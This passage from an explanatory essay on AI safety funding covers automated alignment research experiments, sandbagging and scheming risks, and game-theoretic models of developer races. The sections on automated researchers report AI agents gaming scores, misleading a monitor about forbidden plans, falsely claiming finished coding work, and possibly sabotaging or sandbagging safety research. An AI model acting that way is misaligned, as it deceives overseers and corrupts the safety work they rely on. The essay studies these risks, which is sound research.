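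Whether alignment needs a new theory is also uncertain. Most safety methods that developers use today came from many small improvements, and if that continues, money can do much more than Soares expects. However, work that only a few people can do at a time is fairly cheap, and the important thing is to start it early. Shah and colleagues focus on measures that developers can add to current systems at short notice, but also recommend some investment in slower research, such as the theory of agents and the use of mathematical proof in AI.

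### Problems that decision-makers do not see

All the arguments so far are consistent with extra spending doing some good, but Dai argued in 2025 that it can do harm if it goes to the wrong problems. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are then unlikely to allow an AI's deployment until the problem appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may allow deployment while it is still unsolved. Researchers and funders are also more likely to neglect it.

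Suppose an AI system has one legible problem and one illegible problem. Researchers would solve the illegible problem in five years and, on the present budget, the legible one in six, so the company would release the system with both solved. A donor then pays for twice as many people to work on the legible problem, and they solve it in three years. The company's leaders see no further reason to wait and release the system with the illegible problem unsolved, so the extra money has made the system less safe.

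Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is more valuable than working directly on either legible or illegible ones. Making a problem legible gives leaders a reason to wait and attracts researchers. Several readers complained that he gave no examples, and he later published a list of the problems he had tried to make more legible. One reader suggested gradual disempowerment as an example, in which people slowly lose their influence to AI. This might happen even if every system did what its users asked.

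Developers may also mistake gains in general capability for gains in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of AI models and found that scores on many safety tests rose along with general capability. A company could improve those scores by building a larger model, without doing any safety research. Leaders can therefore learn little from them about whether their safety spending is working, although a test whose scores do not follow capability may also be a poor one.

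Many of Dai's readers doubted that leaders delay deployment even for problems they understand. One mentioned that xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. About a week after that incident, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if somebody clearly demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophe. If these readers are right, solving a legible problem does not bring deployment forward, because nobody was waiting for the solution. That would remove Dai's reason for thinking that such work can do harm, but also much of the benefit of making other problems legible.

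The events of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI's leaders paused training in September and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in response to visible problems. But they had released many earlier models with known faults, and they replaced GPT-6.1 with a model that had a similar weakness.

Dai recognises a counterargument in Christiano's work. Researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, to gain the knowledge and skills for a less legible one, such as aligning models whose work people cannot judge. Stopping research on the first problem would then delay research on the second. Dai would ask how much the second problem depends on the first, and whether an even less legible problem deserves the effort instead.

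One commenter worried instead that fixing visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. The main example was training on human ratings, which teaches a model to produce answers that look good to raters. The anti-scheming experiment carries a similar risk, since training that reduces visible deception could also teach a model to hide its deception.

### A stronger unsafe design at every level

A developer might overcome all these difficulties and still lose to a rival with a more capable, unsafe system. In an old LessWrong post about AI systems that only answer questions, a writer who signs as Steve doubted that people would ever know how to build safe AGI without also being able to build something more powerful and less safe. An AI that has to limit its effects on the world will be less effective than one that doesn't, and somebody will be tempted to build the less safe kind however good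 the safe systems become. Steve concluded that people will have to rely on coordination at some point. He added in 2022 that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but the argument does not depend on his current opinion.

Safe designs are a subset of all possible designs, so the best safe system can't be better than the best system overall. The gap between them could be too small to matter. But a new gap can open each time capability grows, and small losses can compound if each generation of AI helps build the next. A developer whose systems gave up 5% of their capability at every step would have about 60% of its rival's capability after ten steps (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

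Christiano tries to keep the difference small at every level. He takes a method that could produce a powerful but unaligned AI and looks for an aligned version that does nearly as well at little extra cost. If this succeeded for each new method, a rival would gain almost nothing by ignoring safety.

One proposal is to give a person many copies of an AI assistant, forming a team that can answer questions neither the person nor one copy could answer alone. Developers then train a new AI to do what this team does, and use copies of the new AI in a stronger team. If every step preserves alignment, developers get increasingly capable systems without having to trust one that nobody can supervise. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects that there is no concrete version in which all the parts work at once, because solving one difficulty seems to make others worse.

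One participant in a related discussion asked whether the goal was a general procedure that would turn any AI into an equally efficient, aligned one for a fixed amount of work, and thought it obvious that no such procedure exists. A weaker hope is that, for each design, researchers will find either a way to align it or an argument for why they can't. Such an argument could help persuade developers and governments to avoid that design.

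A proof that one design cannot be aligned might not persuade people to stop building AGI, as the same participant pointed out. It would not show that every aligned system will be uncompetitive, and people who want to continue will expect some other design to work. Even if alignment were unsolvable, they could go on believing this as long as some designs remained untried.

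## Whether AI systems can do the missing safety research

Most reasons for doubting that money will be enough depend on people doing the research. Skilled researchers are scarce, and training more takes years. If AI systems could do safety research, a developer could run as many copies as its computing power allowed, and so buy work that it couldn't get by hiring people, whatever its budget.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how this might work before arguing that it could go badly wrong. Their version of the plan has four steps:

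1. Developers build AI agents that are just capable enough to do safety research, and check that they are not scheming.
2. The agents and human researchers work out how to align a slightly more capable generation.
3. They combine their results into an estimate of how likely the new generation is to be scheming.
4. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the new generation to work on aligning its own successor, and the process repeats.

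People hand over more of the safety research to each new generation of AI systems. Each increase in capability has to be small enough that the current generation can do the research the next one requires.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts. He argues that it should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align this weaker system and use its help. If they could align only the weaker system, it might still help them align a superintelligence that they couldn't have aligned alone.

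The plan could also shorten the developer's wait in the earlier 60-unit example, but research that must be done in sequence would go faster only if the systems thought faster than people.

### Ten failures that people can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents as researchers, using agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to reduce ten known faults in small language models (about 2 to 7 billion parameters). The faults included deception, seeking power, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

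For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. A monitor rejected any method that used test questions or copied the answers of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The five agents could read each other's results before trying again.

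The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, for example, the method achieved 30 of the 40 possible percentage points, a share of 0.75. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and the geometric mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore gained little by fixing a fault in only one setting. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

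The agents reduced all ten faults, including on tests they had never seen. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written about at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best AI method outscored the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

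Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them, while the agents could try again many times. Each AI result was also the best of about 150, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The unseen tests help show that the AI methods really worked, but they do not show what the researchers would have achieved with 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

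The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that they did not need much guidance. But they mostly refined already published methods. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their methods were variations on one known approach. The experiment is therefore better evidence that computing power can replace routine research effort than that it can supply a missing idea.

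Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the full plan, in which a weaker model improves a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, gave the model an alignment score of 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full training scored 72%. However, the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to reduce.

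The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, meaning those that people already know how to measure. Earlier successes in 2026 also involved problems that people could already measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Anthropic also reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

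### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate allowance for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

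They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering unaided, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

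The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should probably have started again. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

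Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. The team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

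Since both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. Chen's agents received a score soon after each attempt. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether their evidence was good enough and when to abandon an idea, and they did this badly. But they reported negative results honestly instead of inventing better ones.

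### Research that looks right and is wrong

Carlsmith expects AI to automate some kinds of alignment research sooner than others, depending on how well people can evaluate the results. The easiest case is research that aims to improve a number, as in Chen's experiment. In ordinary science, people also have to interpret results, but further experiments can correct their mistakes. What he calls conceptual research, such as identifying threats from systems that don't exist yet, depends mostly on thinking and argument. People have been much worse at agreeing on what is right in such fields.

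He hopes AI systems can automate the experimental work first, and then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, developers could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with its help. If some way of questioning the AI works there, it may also help people judge alignment research they could not evaluate alone. The two rejected papers suggest that in mid-2026 AI systems were not yet ready to automate even the experimental work.

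One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. For example, two methods of timing how quickly the brain reabsorbs a chemical signal may each give repeatable results but disagree widely because one of them measures something else. People can usually confirm such a mistake if an AI points it out, but when an AI reports that nothing is wrong, they can't tell whether it has missed something. Carlsmith replied that companies will need to solve much the same problem to automate other sciences, so alignment researchers should benefit from their work.

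Bowkis and colleagues think that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive. If developers train them to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some may be errors no human would make, such as giving a test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Models already submit misleading work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

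An assessment can also be wrong because it combines sound studies incorrectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new system has a 50% chance of scheming, and that each of ten studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies therefore provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%, or fifty times as high. AI systems doing this research are especially likely to share such assumptions if they have the same training.

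Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to make AI researchers more reliable. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check, but cannot directly test whether the skill carries over to tasks that people can't check. Developers could also break a difficult question into easier parts for people to judge. Current methods for this do not work well when, as in the example, the answers to different parts depend on the same assumption.

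### Researchers with goals of their own

A scheming AI system doing safety research could sabotage its work or withhold good ideas, which is known as sandbagging. Careful reviewers might catch the sabotage, but they can't easily notice an idea that the system never mentioned.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating affected the methods the researchers reported. However, their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss much more cheating by a system that did. Using many agents may add to the problem, since Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

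Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do top-level safety research might not scheme, especially if they resemble the models of 2025 and work on limited tasks that require no long-term goals. If they did scheme, developers might detect this and train it away. As a last resort, developers could restrict a scheming system and use only the work they could check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this last option frightening, and thinks developers heading towards it should first look for another plan, such as slowing down.

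Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose avoiding the problem by building an AI that has no goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain what it observes, and another that uses these theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to explain events, without rewarding it for changing them or for pleasing people. It could suggest experiments and help researchers build more capable AI safely. It could also estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

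A system like this would have no reason to sabotage safety research if it really had no goals. Bengio and colleagues recognise that goals could emerge unintentionally, and propose safeguards such as a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the world.

It is doubtful whether a Scientist AI could compete with agents. Bengio and colleagues present a research plan without measurements from a working system, and note that the leading companies are concentrating on agents that plan and act on their own. Dai's objection to oracles also applies, because somebody else has to carry out the system's recommendations. Chen's agents tried about 150 methods for each fault. If a person had needed only an hour to set up each trial, setup alone would have taken nearly four working weeks, compared with the agents' two days.

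The disadvantage would be smaller if developers used a Scientist AI only to check the actions of agents. The checks would take time and computing, but the agents could otherwise keep their speed. But developers would still be relying on agents that might have dangerous goals, and the checks would have to be good enough to stop them.

### When only people can check

Even if AI systems do safety research honestly and competently, they may have to wait for people to check their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would take people ten years, including two years of checks that only people can do. If AI does the other eight years of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 years, but the checks still take two. The whole project then takes 2.8 years, which is about 3.6 times faster.

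| Share of steps that only people can check | Overall speed if AI does the rest ten times faster | Overall speed if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Once human checking takes up most of the time, faster AI does little to speed up the research. Developers would gain more from finding ways to check the work with fewer people or in less time. Chen's experiment went quickly partly because people had prepared the tests beforehand, and a program could then score each attempt.

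Carlsmith suggests that human review need not delay the research. AI systems could keep working while people read the results, with people stepping in only if they found a problem. This should work for experiments that developers can repeat, but not for a decision to deploy a new generation of AI systems, because people might find the mistake too late to undo it.

Developers are also using AI to speed up capability research, where a program can often measure success. If only 5% of the steps in capability research need people, then by the same calculation it becomes 6.9 times faster. Without automation, capabilities would advance by ten years' worth of progress during the ten-year safety project. With automation, the project takes only 2.8 years, but capabilities advance in that time by as much as they would have in 19 years at the old pace, so safety research falls further behind.

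Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also raises the question of how alignment can keep up now that AI models help develop their successors. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because some of the more serious faults may appear only when agents work for days. Researchers would then need many long trials to tell whether a method works, instead of half an hour of training and a quick test.

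Carlsmith offers some reasons for hope. AI systems that cheat on tests or tell researchers what they want to hear will slow capability research too, so companies have a strong interest in preventing this. Many safety experiments also need less computing than capability experiments. But one reader thought that capability research might be easier to automate, however much effort people put into alignment. A developer whose attempt at a more capable model fails usually loses time and money and can try again, but may not survive a failure of alignment. Carlsmith agreed that this was quite possible.

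Developers could still improve the balance by giving safety more than Anthropic's 12% share of the computing for automated research. They could also delay the next generation of AI systems until people had finished checking the work on it. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if AI systems turn out to be good safety researchers, because he thinks rushing their work while capabilities rapidly advanced would be very dangerous.

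## How competition cuts the safety that is bought

A developer that holds back its next AI system until people have checked the safety work may be overtaken by a rival that doesn't wait. Several researchers have used game theory to work out how much safety a developer will choose under that pressure. People who hold the sufficiency view see the resulting race to the bottom as the main danger, and these models derive it in a way that others can check.

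### A race between teams

Much of this work starts from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, later republished in a journal. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
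3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner avoids a disaster with probability s.

A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

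Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, μ is also 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both start at total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning to about 51%, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers that payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains by making the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one.

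As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Cutting safety stops being worthwhile at a level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both had kept total safety. But if only one team returned to total safety, it would do even worse, because it would usually lose.

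In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The formulas are different if teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
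| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity makes two ignorant teams completely safe, because neither minds losing enough to take a risk. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak would rarely win without cutting safety and so has little to lose by doing it. If everyone's capability is public and the enmity is 1, the second team would accept almost any risk to win, so the leader is sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore sets its safety level at 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance that it causes a disaster.

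This last result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where cutting corners on safety nearly guarantees victory. In less decisive races, it is better if teams know each other's capabilities.

Risk also depends on the size of the safety tax. If μ is 2, a team that chooses total safety gives up half the range of capabilities instead of all of it. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the three risks fall from 50% to 0%, from 67% to 33%, and from 67% to 42%. Research that lowers the safety tax can therefore reduce the danger both by reducing the capability that each precaution takes away and by giving rivals less to gain from skipping it.

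More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and they are less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### The price of computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who decide how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a weaker developer sometimes wins. In the main version, every developer can cause a disaster, including those that lose.

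If a developer spends Xₚ units of computing on performance and Xₛ on safety, its performance is p = B·Xₚ^β and its odds of avoiding a disaster are s = A·Xₛ^α/p^θ. A and B are constants, α and β measure how much extra computing helps safety and performance respectively, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. In that case, cheaper computing makes safety harder by more than the extra computing can make up for. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and a developer responds to cheaper computing by doubling both kinds of spending. If θ is 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 improve to about 4.8 to 1, so the developer's chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 83%. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 3.4 to 1, or a 77% chance.

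A government or cloud company could also give one developer cheaper computing than its rivals get. A small subsidy can make the world less safe, because it intensifies the race without settling who wins. A very large one makes the world safer, because nobody else can keep up and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing for safety.

In the model, subsidising the more careful developer often backfires if it is only somewhat more careful than its rival. The rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the cut. Subsidising the reckless developer can work better because it no longer has to cut safety as much to stay ahead, and the careful developer is less willing to cut its own safety in response.

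Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they checked these claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values. They also assume the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance made the prize larger, even a developer with no serious rivals might put its cheap computing into performance.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to bring catastrophe.

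The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Winning is worth 1 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −10, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Even the winner expects to lose 1.2 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10). A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects to lose 2. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 1.6. Joining is therefore better for the firm unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by about four percentage points or more, even though all the firms would be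 better off if nobody built AGI.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different kind of model, in which firms choose when to invest, and also finds a "suicide region" where they race despite expecting a loss. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the race, or, like Amodei, call for the whole industry to slow down but do not slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that firms may support common rules partly because the rules would ease pressure from rivals.

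Whether giving every firm more resources helps also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical market size. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical size, they make a catastrophe more likely. Restricting computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry but do harm in a concentrated one.

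These conclusions depend on how each model describes competition. In an earlier model by one of the same researchers, Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. In all the models, competition can make developers choose less safety than they would collectively prefer, but the models differ on whether three firms are safer than ten.

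### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

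The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe development once, that player would win outright with a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points. If both always chose unsafe development, they could expect about 7 points each.

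Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups.

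The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members made unsafe choices 64% of the time. In that version, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 points, compared with 59 for two who always played safe, so these choices were less reckless. The group also had a different mix of nationalities from the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players tended to copy their rival. If a player had last chosen safe development and was about level in the race, a rival's unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that the player would switch to unsafe development next. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

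The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe development, as the paper's title says, is weaker than the evidence for copying. After both players had chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers had not predicted these patterns in advance and warn that they do not establish cause and effect.

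Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition increased unsafe choices. Some people may have chosen the unsafe option simply because it earned them more in each round.

The experiment is only limited evidence about companies. Participants played for a few pounds, and a setback harmed only the player who had it. A company has lawyers, investors and a reputation to protect, and a catastrophe would kill people who had no part in its decisions. The most useful finding for AI policy is probably that making the risk larger did not reliably make people more careful. If the tendency to copy rivals carries over to companies, one company's visible cuts to safety could spread through the industry, even if everyone understood the danger.

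### When total safety is not for sale

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team can remove the risk completely by choosing a safety level of 1. A team that does so may lose the race, but every team knows how to do it. This assumption is stronger than the sufficiency view needs, and it rules out the insufficiency view.

Suppose instead that the best available precautions avoid a disaster only 90% of the time, so a winner with a safety level of s succeeds with probability 0.9s. Every team's expected gain falls by the same proportion, so the teams choose the same safety levels as before. For the first pair of teams, that level is still 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 55%. An agreement that both take every available precaution would lower it to 10%, the risk that remains even with the best precautions.

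The race in the model ends with the first AI, but in reality several developers may build dangerous systems, and each may go on to build more capable ones. If each project carries an independent 10% risk, the chance of getting through all of them falls quickly:

| Projects | Chance of no disaster | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 7 | 48% | 52% |
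| 10 | 35% | 65% |

To keep the total risk across ten projects at 10%, each project would have to be almost ten times safer, with a risk of about 1%. But the risks may not be independent. If all ten developers use the same alignment method and the 10% is the chance that the method doesn't work at all, the projects succeed or fail together and the total risk stays at 10%. The total risk could also grow more slowly if the first safe systems helped make later ones safer, as Cotton-Barratt expects.

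Some later work keeps the original assumption that a safety level of 1 rules out disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by the winner to give away much of its profits, which makes losing less bad and so works like a reduction in enmity. They show that this promise can in theory guarantee full safety, but only because of that assumption. Participants in the experiment could also reduce their risk to zero by always choosing safe development.

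The model of computing prices makes a milder version of the assumption. A developer's chance of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s), which approaches but never reaches 100% as the developer spends more on safety. But if α is 0.5, raising the chance from 90% to 99% without changing performance takes 121 times as much computing for safety.

The same model can represent a safety requirement that rises without limit. To keep the odds of disaster constant, safety computing has to grow in proportion to Xₚ^(θβ/α). If θ is greater than α/β, safety computing must grow faster than performance computing. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, ten times as much performance computing requires about 32 times as much safety computing. Whether AI requires this faster growth depends on θ, which nobody has measured for AGI.

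Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues limit each firm's resources, but they too assume that putting more of them into safety lowers the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which safety research can reduce the danger but never remove it. In its main scenario, developers devote 5% of their computing to safety and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring every developer to devote 25% would lower that chance only to about 54%.

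These models explain why developers may spend too little on safety even when they understand the danger and have effective precautions available. They can't show that enough spending would make AGI safe, because the effectiveness of safety work is an input to each model. That input also determines how much an agreement on spending can reduce the risk. If the best precautions worked only 30% of the time, the same agreement between the first two teams would lower the chance of disaster from 85% to 70%.

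## What slower development adds to spending

In the race models above, a developer chooses a safety level and reaches it immediately. Real safety research takes time, and if money can't shorten it much, an agreement to develop more slowly could achieve something that an agreement to spend more could not. Some economic models from 2026 treat safety as something that builds up over months or years, which makes it possible to compare the two agreements.

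### Knowledge that builds up

Gan's model of competing developers covers the 18 months from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, the same period as the earlier estimate for a one-third safety budget. A developer's computing power, K, doubles every six months. The developer uses a share x of it for capability research, a share s for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

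Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

where φ(F) is how productive research is when a model of capability F helps with it. This productivity rises tenfold over the period. Safety knowledge, S, starts at 0 and grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ · y(s), with y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05)

where σ is 0.086 a month, the rate of learning when safety gets 5% of the computing. Half of that learning needs no safety computing at all, for instance because developers learn from watching their models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

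The hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the monthly hazard from having systems of capability F in use, and k(F) is the hazard from each further step in capability, since nobody knows the properties of a stronger model until it exists. Knowledge reduces both by the same factor, e^(−S). If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

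After a year with 5% of computing on safety, S is 12 × 0.086, or about 1.03, and e^(−1.03) is 0.36. Every later hazard is then 36% of what it would have been without that year's research. With a 25% share, y is ½ + ½√5, or about 1.62, so S reaches 1.67 and later hazards fall to 19%. The same formulas give the other figures here:

| Share of computing on safety | Time needed to halve later hazards | Hazard left after one year | Hazard left after two years |
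|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 8 months | 36% | 13% |
| 25% | 5 months | 19% | 4% |
| All of it | 3 months | 6% | 0.4% |

A year of safety work with five times the usual computing achieves as much as about 19 months with the usual amount, but less than two years would.

### Time spent with dangerous systems

Slowing down also adds risk, because it spreads the same steps in capability over more months, and during each of those months people live with systems that could cause a catastrophe. It doesn't reduce the danger of the steps themselves, which depends on how far capability rises rather than how fast.

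At full speed, H is about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Half of H comes from systems in use. A month of delay lowers H by about 0.11 because developers know more when they reach each level, and raises it by about 0.03 because they spend longer there. The net fall of 0.083 reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

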